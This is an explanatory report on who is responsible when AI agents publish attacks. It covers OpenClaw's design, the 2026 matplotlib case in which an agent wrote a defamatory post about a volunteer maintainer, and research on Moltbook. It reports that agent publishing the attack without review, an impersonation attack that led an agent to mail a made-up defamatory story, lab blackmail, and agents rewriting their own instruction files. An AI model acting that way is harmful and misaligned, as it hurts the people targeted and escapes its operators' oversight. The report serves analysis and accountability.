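# Responsibility for Blackmail and Hostile Messages Written by AI Agents

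## What makes up an AI agent, and who controls each part?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so it can post on websites, send mail or run commands as well as write text. In 2026, agents published personal attacks on real people. The best-known target was a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python plotting library. Agents have also written blackmail messages in laboratory tests. People disagree about whether such text is the act of a machine with its own aims or the output of a program carrying out what humans set up through prompts, personality files, tools and account keys. The dispute is hard to settle in general terms because several parties each supply part of an agent, and all of them may have contributed to a hostile post.

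The developer is the company that trains the underlying model, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The framework author writes the software around the model. The operator is the person or organisation that sets up a particular agent, holds its accounts and keeps it running. Platforms host what the agent publishes, and third parties write much of what it reads. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) divides these parties similarly, into providers, owners and non-owners. For that study, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents with real email accounts and chat channels. The paper also sets out a sensible rule for the whole subject, which is that a phrase like "the agent decided" is shorthand for observable behaviour and implies no intent.

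### From wake-up to publication

Much of the real-world evidence concerns OpenClaw, an open-source framework that runs continuously on the operator's computer or a rented server. It connects a model the operator chooses to chat apps, mail, files and the web. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* describes a single run: a message comes in, the software assembles a prompt, the model responds, and the software executes any tool calls and saves a record.

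A person often starts the run, either the operator typing an instruction or a stranger writing to the agent's inbox, but a timer can also start it. In spring 2026, OpenClaw's timer, called the heartbeat, woke an agent every 30 minutes under the usual default settings. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* guide includes the preset prompt, which begins "Read HEARTBEAT.md if it exists (workspace context). Follow it strictly." HEARTBEAT.md is a checklist in the agent's folder. The software sends this prompt in the slot for a user's message, so the transcript contains a "user" turn that no person typed. The framework flags such runs internally, but someone reading the transcript could mistake this turn for a human instruction. The framework author chose the interval and the wording, and the operator can change both or switch the timer off. OpenClaw has since folded heartbeats into ordinary scheduled jobs, but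 according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, first setup still creates a "Proactive check" that normally runs every 30 minutes.

Agents that have timers may still take little initiative. In the laboratory of Shapira and colleagues, humans started most of the agents' actions. The agents very rarely used their timers to push a goal forward, and they tended to ask for detailed instructions even after an owner had told them to act autonomously. The timers were buggy for part of the study, which may explain some of this, but the pattern held after an upgrade. In Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* (2026), however, a researcher reports that OpenClaw took initiative when it ran on Anthropic's Claude but kept asking for permission when it ran on OpenAI's Codex. This is one user's impression, but it suggests that the choice of model, which the operator makes, affects how much an agent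 does unprompted.

Next the software builds the prompt. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains that the model has no access to its history or capabilities unless the software includes them in the prompt. Most of the prompt comes from plain text files. OpenClaw's *Agent runtime* lists AGENTS.md for operating instructions, USER.md for facts about the operator, MEMORY.md for long-term memory and SOUL.md for "Persona, boundaries, tone".

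SOUL.md matters most to arguments about blame, yet an operator may not have written any of it, because the framework author ships a stock version. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." It includes instructions to have opinions and to check before taking public actions that nobody asked for. The line "This file is yours to evolve" appears near the end, along with a request to tell the user about any change. The framework author, the operator and the agent can therefore all write parts of the file. The Hugging Face researcher found that SOUL.md contained mostly stock text, plus a short section the agent had added about things it had learned. In *Agents of Chaos*, the agents could rewrite every file in their folders, including their operating instructions.

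Edits like these can contribute to drift, a change in an agent's behaviour as its memory, surroundings or own edits alter what it reads about itself. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes an experiment that varied the personality file, the model and the operating rules one at a time. The experimenters did not let any agent edit SOUL.md, citing the drift reported in the matplotlib case.

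None of this text can force the model to comply. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a limit in SOUL.md works only through the model's interpretation of it, and that a firm limit needs a hard-coded check when the model calls a tool. The template's advice to check before going public also depends on the model's interpretation. The notes on tools in AGENTS.md offer guidance on using them, while software settings determine which tools are available.

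The prompt also includes text written by other people, such as emails, comments and web pages. A model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, and Shapira and colleagues conclude that prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material the agent reads, is a structural feature of these systems. A platform can also insert instructions openly. Agents join Moltbook, a Reddit-style social network for AI agents, by installing a file that has them fetch a fresh checklist from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and carry it out. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) compared archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and found six changes within 40 days. Hard limits, such as a cap on posting, changed behaviour immediately, but advice had no effect until Moltbook made it a step in the checklist. One redesign in March halved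 the daily number of posts without any operator having to change a file.

The software then sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a reply or a request for a tool call. The developer influences this step through training, which makes some outputs likely and others rare. To request a tool call, the model produces text that names a tool and supplies its inputs ("post this comment in that thread"), and the surrounding software does the posting. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) bases an argument on this division. It uses the word "agent" only for the coordinating software, and it holds that software responsible for acting on the model's output, "No matter how inappropriate the LLM's response". Software cannot be held responsible in the ordinary sense, but the coordinating software is the last place where a person could have installed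 a check.

A standard OpenClaw setup often has no check before an agent acts. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* states that commands on the operator's machine run without approval prompts by default, and that this is intentional. An operator can require approvals, and a plugin can block a tool call or cancel an outgoing message. When an agent publishes a post that nobody has reviewed, a framework author has usually chosen a permissive default and an operator has left it in place, deliberately or through neglect.

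Finally, the post appears under an account on a platform, which sets its own rules about who may open an account. Registering an agent on Moltbook takes a single automated request, after which a human confirms the agent by email and a post on X. On its next run, the agent also reads the replies to its post.

### What an API key shows

An agent usually holds at least two credentials, one for the model and one for the platform where it posts. Either may be an API key, a secret code sent with each request. OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* defines the key as a unique code that identifies "your requests". Google Cloud's *Why and when to use API keys* states more precisely that the key identifies the calling project, meaning the application or site, while a separate authentication token identifies the person using that application or site. Another Google help page states that the key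 "does not identify a principal", meaning the person or account whose permissions apply.

An API key can show which account paid for a model's output, or which account a post came from. This often helps identify the operator, but not always. OpenAI's *Can I share my API key with my teammate/coworker?* warns that sharing a key can obscure who used what. Zerhoudi and colleagues found API keys in public Moltbook posts, where any reader could copy them. An operator who runs a downloadable model at home doesn't need a key from the model's developer.

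A key does not show who decided on the content, because the same key accompanies the request whether the operator dictated every word, the heartbeat triggered the agent overnight or a stranger's email redirected it. To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs the interaction log, which is the time-stamped record of prompts, model outputs, tool calls and approvals. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) calls the problem of linking harmful behaviour to the responsible operator "agent attribution". Solving that problem would identify the operator but would not establish who chose the attack.

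### Six ways a hostile message can come about

It is useful to distinguish directed from undirected output. Output is directed if a human ordered the hostile content, or saw and approved it before it was sent. It is undirected if no human did either, even though humans configured the agent. Six cases cover most situations.

| Case | What people did | Who settled on the hostile content |
|---|---|---|
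| Dictated text | A person writes the message and has the agent post it | That person |
| Ordered attack | A person tells the agent to attack a target, and the model supplies the wording | That person, apart from the wording |
| Combative configuration | An operator gives the agent an aggressive personality and leaves it running | No human, though the operator raised the odds |
| Harmless task | An operator delegates ordinary work, and the model's output turns into an attack | No human |
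| Drift or redirection | The agent's files and memory change over time, or a third party plants instructions | No human in drift; the third party in redirection |
| Human impostor | A person posts through an account that passes for an agent's | That person |

An operator who reads a draft attack and allows it to be sent has directed it, even if they wrote little or none of it.

Responsibility is harder to assign when an operator configures an agent to be combative. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* offers a prompt that operators can paste in to make an agent blunter. The prompt calls for strong opinions, removes any rule that sounds corporate and permits swearing, though it also asks for "Charm over cruelty", and the guide includes a caution about tone in public replies. An operator who pastes in this prompt hasn't ordered an attack on anyone, but has changed what the agent is likely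 to write after, for example, a stranger rejects its work.

*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026), a study of Moltbook, argues that the humans who create agents determine their core behaviour, and it likens the agents to "directed personas". That claim seems too strong when an operator has kept the default SOUL.md and the agent takes instructions from a platform every half hour. 10a Labs itself acknowledges that there can be results "that no single human directly controls".

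*Acting with AI* (2026) describes a case that starts with a harmless task, which it calls the reputational attack agent. An operator authorises a broad goal, and the agent then allegedly turns criticism into a personal attack and publishes it without human review. According to the paper, the evidence is likely to be a messy mix of configuration files, scheduled tasks, blog drafts, operator prompts and platform logs. The order of events matters because a single operator prompt telling the agent to hit back, sent between authorisation and publication, would make this an attack the operator ordered.

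Shapira and colleagues showed how an outsider can redirect an agent. A researcher impersonated an agent's owner by taking on the owner's display name, a trick that had worked earlier in a new private channel. The researcher then gave the agent an invented, defamatory story about a named man and told it to spread the story as widely as possible. The agent mailed the story to its entire contact list. A human had fully directed that message, but the human was an outsider and the real owner had no part in it. OpenClaw's security page describes most failures as cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked". Such attempts do not always work. The same agent had detected the false name in a channel where it could compare user IDs, and in another test an agent refused more than fourteen variants of a fake-authority trick.

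10a Labs reports that Moltbook's design lets people pose as agents by using scripts to post through agent accounts. 10a Labs also documents two spam campaigns, which peaked at about 5,000 posts in one minute.

### Accusation, insult, defamation, threat and blackmail

Suppose a maintainer rejects code that an agent submitted. Writing that he did so out of prejudice is an accusation, a claim of wrongdoing that may be true or false. Calling him a pathetic gatekeeper is an insult, which expresses contempt and gives readers little to check. Writing that he took a rival's money to reject the code, when he did not, is defamation, a false factual claim that harms his reputation. "Your private messages go online tomorrow" is a threat, a warning of harm to come. "Merge the code or your private messages go online" is blackmail, a demand backed by a threat.

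These definitions follow everyday usage, while courts apply narrower tests that vary by country. One text can fit several definitions. Blackmail requires both a demand and a threat of harm not yet carried out, so an attack that is already public and contains no demand is not blackmail, however much damage it does.

Press reports often call all of these blackmail, which makes a published tirade and a laboratory model's private ultimatum sound like the same event. Research categories do not match the everyday words either. 10a Labs sorted 228,684 Moltbook posts and classed 18.28% as harmful. The largest share, 12.88% of all posts, was classed as "manipulative", which ranges from flattery to fear appeals. 10a Labs concedes that this class may be too broad. Another 3.7% were classed as toxic (insults, harassment and hate speech) and 1.48% as malicious (scams and password theft). No class is specific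 to threats or blackmail, so the 18% figure does not show how common either is.

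## Did a person direct the attack on a matplotlib maintainer?

Judging by the public evidence, a person probably did not direct the attack. But only the operator has seen the prompts, and much of what people cite as proof that the agent acted unprompted shows only that a machine wrote the words, not who chose the target and the tone.

### A small code change and a refusal

On 10 February 2026, a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun sent matplotlib a pull request, a proposed code change for maintainers to review. The account went by MJ Rathbun, apparently after Mary Jane Rathbun, a Smithsonian zoologist who specialised in crustaceans. In a short note, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Willison (2026) took the crab, shrimp and lobster symbols on the profile as a sign of OpenClaw. The note takes its title from the maintainer's own account of the incident.

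The pull request from crabby-rathbun (2026) made a minor change, swapping certain calls to one array function for a faster equivalent. Rathbun's *First Open Source Contribution* (2026), a post on the agent's blog dated the same day, says that the first attempt used a script that replaced all 52 uses of the function in 20 files and broke the build almost immediately. The revised version changed three files, and the blog reported a 36% speedup.

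Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, closed the request. Shambaugh (2026) explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that coding agents had been flooding the project with poor submissions, so matplotlib required a human in the loop who could show that they understood any new code. This task was also labeled "Good first issue". In part two of the series, Shambaugh adds that he had found the speedup himself and spent longer describing and benchmarking it than the fix would have taken, so that a newcomer would have something easy to learn on. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile and machine-specific to merge from anyone, but the original refusal was based on who submitted the code. The agent's complaint that nobody had reviewed the code on its merits seems to have been accurate.

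### What the agent published

The next day, a post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story" appeared on the agent's blog. It claimed that Shambaugh had closed the request out of prejudice, that he felt threatened by an AI's competence and that he was protecting his "little fiefdom". It mainly accused him of hypocrisy, on the grounds that matplotlib had merged similar speedups by him, including one of 25%, yet he had closed the agent's request for a 36% speedup. The post also used personal information from elsewhere on the web to argue that he was "better than this". According to Shambaugh, it presented invented details as fact. The agent then linked to the post in a comment on the closed pull request.

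A second post, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), is the closest thing to a public record of the steps in the attack. Under the heading "Counterattack", it lists the writing of a "scathing blog post", its publication and the comment linking to it. It also includes the commands the agent used to look up Shambaugh's contributions, and records that the agent had to delete and repost the first comment because its link was bad. The lessons at the end include "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". The post contains no instruction from a human. This is weak evidence that nobody directed the attack, because a blog post is not an interaction log and a model writing in character as MJ Rathbun would be unlikely to mention an operator.

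Neither post contains a threat. In the attack post, the agent appeals to readers, asking whether they will let "gatekeepers like Scott Shambaugh" decide who contributes. This implies a demand at most, and Shambaugh does read the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. The second post comes closest to a threat where it lists next steps, which are to watch whether he "doubles down", perhaps appeal to other maintainers, and document future incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights". But the damaging material was already public, and the agent never offered to withdraw it in exchange for a merge. The posts therefore contain accusations, insults and possibly defamation, but not blackmail. Shambaugh does mention "blackmail threats" in his summary, but there he is describing what he fears agents may do next, and he goes on to ask what would have happened if the agent had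 found something truly compromising.

The agent apologised within days, on the pull request and on its blog. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied a Developer* quotes the agent's promise to read project policies first and to keep replies "focused on the work, not the people". The attack stayed online, and the agent kept sending code to other projects.

By then people had read the post, and Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog. Ars Technica, a technology news site, then published an article on the case with quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him. The site withdrew the article, but the error is a reason to prefer the primary posts to the early press coverage.

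### What the operator admitted

About six days after the attack, an anonymous person came forward as the agent's operator. Part four of Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reprints the main passages of their statement. The operator described "a kind of social experiment" to find out whether an agent could fix bugs in scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw in an isolated virtual machine and had its own accounts, so it couldn't reach the operator's personal data. The operator had it create scheduled jobs to check GitHub mentions, find projects, write code, open pull requests and respond to issues. The operator also told it to set up a website and blog frequently, so the operator could read about its work there instead of receiving messages.

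They switched between several models from several providers. Shambaugh points out that, as a result, no single company saw everything the agent was doing. The model that produced the attack apparently remains unknown.

The operator wrote "I did not instruct it to attack your GH profile" (GH is GitHub) and "I did not review the blog post prior to it posting". The operator also wrote, between these two denials, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The operator almost certainly left out a "not", since the surrounding statements are denials and the operator insists throughout on having given little guidance. The slip doesn't support a conclusion either way.

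The operator said that most of their messages were five or ten words long, and that when the agent reported a comment on a pull request, they usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". It is unclear from the operator's statement whether this happened with Shambaugh's refusal. If it did, the operator gave up a chance to see the reply in advance, but the attack would still count as undirected.

The operator says that when the agent reported the angry reaction, they replied only, "you should act more professional". In part three of the series, Shambaugh quotes a comment from the agent's account that instead describes guidance to "work out issues with maintainers" and "not waste tokens arguing". Both versions place the guidance after the attack. They may refer to different messages, or the model may have invented its version. The same comment mistakenly named the agent's own account as the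 party that had deployed the agent.

The operator did not explain why they left the agent running for six days after the attack. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes their conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and asked GitHub to keep the account visible as a public record. The operator went further. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* reports that the agent's profile announced an indefinite halt, and that the operator deleted the virtual machine and its server, "rendering internal structure unrecoverable". Whatever the motive, the deletion probably destroyed the interaction log, which was the best evidence of who chose the attack.

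### The personality file

The operator also released the agent's SOUL.md. It opens "You're not a chatbot. You're important. Your a scientific programming God!", where OpenClaw's stock version has "You're becoming someone." Under the heading "Don't stand down" is an instruction not to let humans or other AIs "bully or intimidate you". Other entries are instructions to have strong opinions, call things out and support free speech. The restraints are short. One line reads "Charm over cruelty, but no sugarcoating", and a section called "The Only Real Rule" reads "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game."

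Shambaugh is struck by how ordinary this file is. It contains no jailbreak (text designed to trick a model into bypassing its safety training) and no instruction to harm anyone. Theahura, a writer he quotes, calls it "a very tame configuration". Each line is tame on its own, but together they describe the agent as a genius in its trade, tell it to hold its ground when it is right, and prepare it to treat opposition as bullying. An agent with these instructions could easily see a maintainer as a bully for rejecting working code because a machine wrote it.

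It is less clear who wrote the lines. The operator could not say when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added to the file or changed, and mentioned that the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on. But a language model probably didn't write the free-speech entry, because it misspells "amendment", a mistake that people make far more often than models do. The "Your" in "Your a scientific programming God" also suggests a human author.

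Some of the other lines may have come from a template rather than from the operator's own writing or the agent's edits. Several of them, including the phrase "Charm over cruelty", match the ready-made prompt in OpenClaw's personality guide. If the operator pasted in that prompt or a variant of it, the file would contain machine-sounding text even without any drift.

A farewell post on the agent's blog included a matching copy of SOUL.md, without the last few lines. Shambaugh counts the match in favour of the operator's story, but it is weak evidence because both copies came from systems the operator controlled. Neither copy has an edit history, so outsiders cannot check what the file contained on the day of the attack.

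### Three explanations and their odds

Shambaugh assigns odds to three explanations. He gives 75% to autonomous operation, in which the agent wrote and published the post without the operator instructing, reviewing or approving it. He gives 20% to an operator who ordered the attack, or saw it happening and approved it. He gives the remaining 5% to a human pretending to be an AI, who either wrote the post personally or prompted a chatbot by hand.

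He divides the first explanation in two but doesn't give separate odds. In one version, the operator wrote the combative personality file more or less as published, and the attack was a predictable result of negligence or apathy. The misspellings and the operator's talk of an experiment support this version. So does the file's rule that the agent must tell the user about any edit, because an operator who received such notices would have known about a rewrite.

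In the other version, the agent gradually changed the file through its own edits. As evidence, Shambaugh cites the default text inviting the agent to edit the file, the lines that sound like AI prose, the limited supervision, and two entries that the operator could not date. He suspects a mix of the two versions, in which the operator supplied several lines, the agent changed or added some, and nobody watched closely.

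In part four of his series, Shambaugh counts a combative personality file as autonomous operation, so the 75% is not the probability that no human supplied the aggression. In part two, he had counted a file that told the agent to retaliate as the human's doing, along with a direct prompt. If cases with an operator-written file make up more than a third of the 75%, the probability that a human supplied the hostility, by order or by configuration, is over half.

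Much of the evidence listed for autonomous operation is good reason to think that a model wrote the attack, but it doesn't show whether a person requested it. The agent had an established blog and a history of GitHub activity. Its research and its two long posts came too fast for a person to have produced by hand. The posts are full of dashes, bold type, headers and lists, while the operator's statement rambles, contains spelling errors and uses the curly apostrophes of a word processor. But an operator who typed "write something angry about this guy" would have got the same speed and style from the same accounts.

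Fewer pieces of evidence help to show whether a person ordered the attack. Some suggest that nobody did. The operator denied involvement and eventually came forward. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which does not fit well with trolling, and there was little reason beforehand to expect the post to spread. Even the apology is ambiguous, since it may have come after the operator's message about acting more professionally.

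Some facts suggest that the operator may have ordered the attack. The operator is anonymous and unverifiable, waited six days to come forward, and could have messaged the agent at any point. They published their statement on the agent's blog, which shows that they could post there themselves. Someone might have staged the episode for attention or out of ideology. Profit is another possible motive, because a cryptocurrency named RATHBUN appeared within an hour or two of the story taking off on the forum Hacker News, but Shambaugh thinks opportunists unconnected with the operator probably created it.

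His main evidence for a human impostor is that no attack of this type had happened before and that an early estimate attributed 54% of the activity on Moltbook to humans posing as bots. That estimate concerns a different site, and he acknowledges that it may include people who merely prompted their agents.

### What 59 hours of activity can show

The activity data are the most reliable evidence in the case because they come from GitHub's records, not from the operator. Shambaugh collected the account's public actions using a method that a reader, Robert Lehmann, had sent him. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 continuous hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack came 8 hours into this period. Shambaugh took the pattern as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time.

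Bayes' rule shows why that conclusion is too broad. It multiplies the probability of each explanation before the evidence by the chance of seeing that evidence if the explanation were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The following numbers are illustrative, not Shambaugh's.

Suppose someone starts with a 40% probability that an agent attacked without being ordered to, 40% that an agent acted on an order, and 20% that a human typed everything by hand. An agent on a timer would naturally run for 59 hours, so the chance of such a run is perhaps 80% if nobody gave an order. An agent that received an order would have been on the same timer before and after it, but a more involved operator might sometimes pause it, so the chance is perhaps 70%. A human would have to stay awake for two and a half days or fake the pattern, which has perhaps a 1% chance.

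| Explanation | Before | Chance of a 59-hour run | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, attack not ordered | 40% | 80% | 0.320 | 53.2% |
| Agent, attack ordered | 40% | 70% | 0.280 | 46.5% |
| Human typing by hand | 20% | 1% | 0.002 | 0.3% |

The probability of a human typist falls from one in five to about one in three hundred. The odds between the other two explanations barely change, from even to 8 to 7 in favour of an unordered attack. Different starting percentages would give different final ones, but the data would still favour an unordered attack over a human typist by 80 to 1 and over an ordered attack by only 8 to 7. The data would strongly favour an unordered attack over an ordered one only for a reader who believed that operators who order attacks usually switch their agents off for part of the week.

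The 80 to 1 ratio also applies to the account as a whole. A person with access to the blog could have dictated a single post in the middle of an automated run, and the timestamps would look much the same. That would count as an attack ordered by a person.

The remaining evidence would have to favour an unordered attack by a factor of about 3.3 to raise the odds from 8:7 to Shambaugh's own 75:20. That is a modest factor, and his odds seem reasonable, but they are uncertain. Most of the remaining evidence came from the operator or from accounts the operator controlled, so treating the items as independent would overstate their combined weight. The denial adds very little by itself, since an operator who had ordered the attack would have at least as much reason to deny it.

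### The case for a human hand

Daniel Feenberg raised the central objection early, in a comment on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), a blog post that drew attention to the case. He wrote, "We don't know it is 'autonomous' unless we see the prompt." The operator's statement did not resolve this, because it came without prompts or logs, and anyone in the operator's position would want to play down their part. Another commenter doubted that any current agent could have done this without some prompting by a user. A third replied that people with experience of OpenClaw considered it entirely possible, partly because the software's local memory can sustain a long campaign. Even if the agent could have acted alone, outsiders would need the log to know whether it did, and they face this difficulty with almost any agent.

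Before the attack, the agent's blog carried a post titled "Today's Topic" that contained only a template, with bracketed slots for a topic, a key insight and an interesting discovery. Gizmodo, writing while the operator was still unknown, inferred from this post that someone had directed the agent to produce a stream of hyperbolic posts, which would make a careless individual responsible. The operator later confirmed part of this by admitting to an instruction to blog frequently. A standing instruction to write about everything that happens, with insights, makes a post about the refusal likely, but not an attack on the maintainer's character, for which the template has no slot.

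Évelyne, a reader who commented on Shambaugh's fourth post, suspected that a person had directed the attack because its tone seemed to break too sharply from the rest of the blog. She had also seen capable models fail to stay consistent when playing simpler characters than this one. She imagined an operator who enjoyed playing MJ Rathbun, took the refusal personally and prompted the agent to retaliate while hiding behind the character.

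The post of 10 February is a dry account of a failed build that blames the agent's own "blind replacement", and a day later the blog was describing a war. But nobody had opposed the agent when it wrote the first post, so an instruction like "Don't stand down" would not yet have applied. The operator also had a habit of switching models, and a change of model overnight could alter the tone without any new instruction. The two posts are also similar in format. *Two Hours of War* is still a work diary, with benchmark figures, lessons learned and a list of obstacles, and it includes the "Counterattack" as one more completed task. The change of tone should therefore raise the odds of an ordered attack only slightly.

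Shambaugh had noted in part two that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a piece through their own websites, whereas this agent wrote one. A reader named "ag" replied that a person would have asked for an emotional response arguing against discrimination, rather than a hit piece, and that a model might well comply. This is the most useful of the objections because it shows how little direction an ordered attack would have needed. Such a request gives more direction than "you respond, dont ask me" and less than a plain order to attack someone, and the published posts could look identical in all three cases.

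The public evidence has changed little since February. No prompt history, log or earlier version of SOUL.md seems to have been released. In March, Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) still wrote that an agent "allegedly" produced the post. AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a reprint of Shambaugh's first account, appears under an incident title with the same qualification.

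### Does the answer matter?

Shambaugh has said repeatedly that people make too much of this question. In his second post he called the choice between malicious operators and badly supervised agents "a distinction with little difference", and in the fourth he wrote that the exact scenario doesn't matter. He thinks both answers are worrying. If an operator ordered the attack, then one person with a hundred agents can research and defame thousands of people, with little risk of being traced. If nobody ordered it, then software attacked a person who was in its way. He adds that if an agent can start behaving like this by accident, it would be easy to make one do so on purpose.

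He is right about the damage to his reputation, which doesn't depend on whether a person directed the attack. An employer who searches for his name, or a chatbot that screens job applications, finds the same post. The readers who took the agent's side did so without needing to know who had prompted it.

A victim also has more to fear if a person ordered the attack, even if the text is identical. In part three of his write-up, the maintainer says he coped well partly because he had already identified the author as an AI agent, and so understood that the rant did not come from "an obsessive human who might wish me physical harm". That reassurance holds only if no such human was behind the agent. Someone who uses an agent to punish a stranger may come back with another account, and may know where the stranger lives. A neglected agent stops when somebody switches it off, as this one did.

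Whether a person directed the attack matters more clearly for blame. The reader "ag" thought it very important to know who had done it, and suspected that leaving this unclear lets people pass off deliberate bad behaviour as innocent error. A commenter on Schneier's post compared agents to cars and guns, whose users are responsible for what they do with them, but added that intent, malice and negligence remain open questions, as with any tool. On Slashdot, one commenter said the person who ran the software was responsible whether or not it was autonomous. Another replied that the operator had never told it to attack anyone and had barely paid attention.

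Those last two positions are compatible. An operator can be answerable for what an agent did without having intended it, and how much blame neglect deserves is a separate question. Shambaugh relies on the same distinction when he attributes the attack under a combative file to "negligence / apathy", which would not describe an attack someone had ordered.

Whether a person directed the attack also affects how similar attacks could be prevented. Matias (2026), a researcher who linked to Shambaugh's post in November and asked whether anyone was collecting examples of harassment by agents, expects "both unintentional & directed harassment" to become more common. Requiring a human to approve each post would probably have stopped the MJ Rathbun attack if nobody had ordered it, but an operator who wanted the attack would have approved it.

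## Can outsiders tell an agent's own post from a directed one?

Outsiders usually can't tell, at least from the post alone. They can often show that software published a message, and sometimes that it appeared too fast for a person to have typed it, but a person may still have asked for the content. Most of the research on this problem concerns Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, where in early 2026 many readers took hostile manifestos as a sign of what machines want.

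### The manifestos and the open database

Moltbook opened in late January 2026. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. Their posts included manifestos declaring humanity obsolete, as well as talk of a religion called Crustafarianism and a private language that humans could not follow. Elon Musk called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity."

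Li also collects findings that soon cast doubt on this picture. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that Moltbook had left its database open to anyone. The records showed about 17,000 human accounts behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed, or 88 agents per account. The database also exposed the API keys used to post under each agent's name, and the news site 404 Media found that the flaw let anyone post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from AI, found that several of the most widely shared screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on Moltbook.

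The 17,000 figure counts the people who registered agents, not the people who wrote posts, and someone with 88 agents is unlikely to be typing for all of them. Most of the 1.5 million agents may never have posted, since Li's two-week collection contains only 55,932 active accounts. The posting flaw matters more here because it means that a post under an agent's name did not necessarily come from that agent. Moltbook's test for keeping humans out did not help much either. *When Agents Talk* notes that a person could solve it by hand or with a language model. Impersonation was therefore easy, but this evidence does not establish how common it was.

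### Why a single post can't settle the question

In *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) argue that better detection software would not solve the problem. They assign each post a hidden value of 0 if the agent generated it autonomously or 1 if a human directed it. They then ask whether an outsider could work out that value from the post's text, timing, community, votes and replies.

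Any post that an agent wrote without direction could have looked the same if its operator had privately told it to write about that topic, in that community's style, at around that time. Outsiders can't see whether the operator did, so the evidence fits both a directed post and an undirected one. The paper calls this a conjecture and acknowledges that real instructions range from "be helpful" to exact dictation. It uses the two extremes because, if outsiders can't tell those apart, they can't make finer distinctions either.

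The paper allows one exception. If an agent responds to an event nobody could have predicted, and does so sooner than a person could have written and sent an instruction, the response is more likely to be the agent's own. A slow response proves nothing, because the agent may have been waiting for its next wake-up.

If an agent attacked someone within seconds of a refusal, the speed would show that nobody ordered the attack in reaction to that refusal. But the operator could still have told the agent a week earlier to go after anyone who rejected its code. In the matplotlib case, timing can't rule out even an order given after the refusal, because the operator had plenty of time to step in.

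Evidence about a single post can still be useful. A directed post can look exactly like an undirected one, but the two may not be equally likely to look that way. Similarly, a signature on a contract counts as evidence even though a good forger could copy it perfectly, because most signatures are genuine.

Suppose an outsider reads a hostile post by an agent and thinks it equally likely that the operator ordered it and that nobody did. The outsider then learns that the post advertises a cryptocurrency the operator sells. If 30% of ordered posts would do that, and only 3% of unordered ones, the odds become 10 to 1 that the operator ordered it. This is strong evidence but not proof, because an agent could have mentioned the coin unprompted.

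*Behind the Prompt* also argues that outsiders can learn about large groups of agents even if they can't classify single posts. It sorted nearly 47,000 Moltbook agents by signals such as a verified email address, a linked owner and reputation points. The 40% with the strongest signals were active in 2.31 communities on average, against 1.15 for the bottom 40%, and they received more upvotes per post. These differences don't show which group took more orders from humans. To estimate that, researchers would need a sample of posts whose origin they knew, and nobody has published one for Moltbook.

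### The timing method

Li tried to tell agents' own posts from directed ones by looking at when agents post. OpenClaw agents wake on a timer, and Li took Moltbook's instructions to mean that they check the site every four hours or more. An agent left to itself should therefore post at fairly regular intervals, and a person prompting it at odd times should make those intervals less regular.

Li measures how regularly an agent posts using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean. Li classifies values below 0.5 as autonomous, values above 1.0 as human-influenced, and values in between as ambiguous.

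Suppose an account publishes six posts in 20 hours, with gaps of 4, 5, 4, 3 and 4 hours between them. The mean gap is 4 hours, and the squared differences from it are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, which average 0.4. The square root is about 0.63, and dividing that by the mean gives a coefficient of variation of about 0.16. Li's method would label this account autonomous.

The second account's gaps are 1, 1, 2, 1 and 15 hours. The mean is again 4 hours, but the squared differences from the mean are 9, 9, 4, 9 and 121, which average 30.4. The square root is about 5.5, and dividing it by the mean gives a coefficient of 1.38, so this account would count as human-influenced.

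Li's data cover Moltbook's first fourteen days and contain 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments. Li calculates the coefficient only from posts, because agents may answer comments at any time, and only for accounts with at least five posts. Of the 9,838 accounts that qualify, Li classifies 15.3% as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as ambiguous.

The middle figure, 54.8%, is probably the source of the estimate Shambaugh cited, that humans posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook's activity. But Li did not measure activity. The figure is the share of accounts with five or more posts that were labelled "human-influenced". It represents 5,387 accounts, fewer than one in ten of those in the data. The label would cover an operator who occasionally types a short prompt and lets the model write the post, so it doesn't mean that a human was posing as a bot. Li says the method can't separate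 manipulation from testing, ordinary collaboration or performance art.

### Irregular agents and punctual humans

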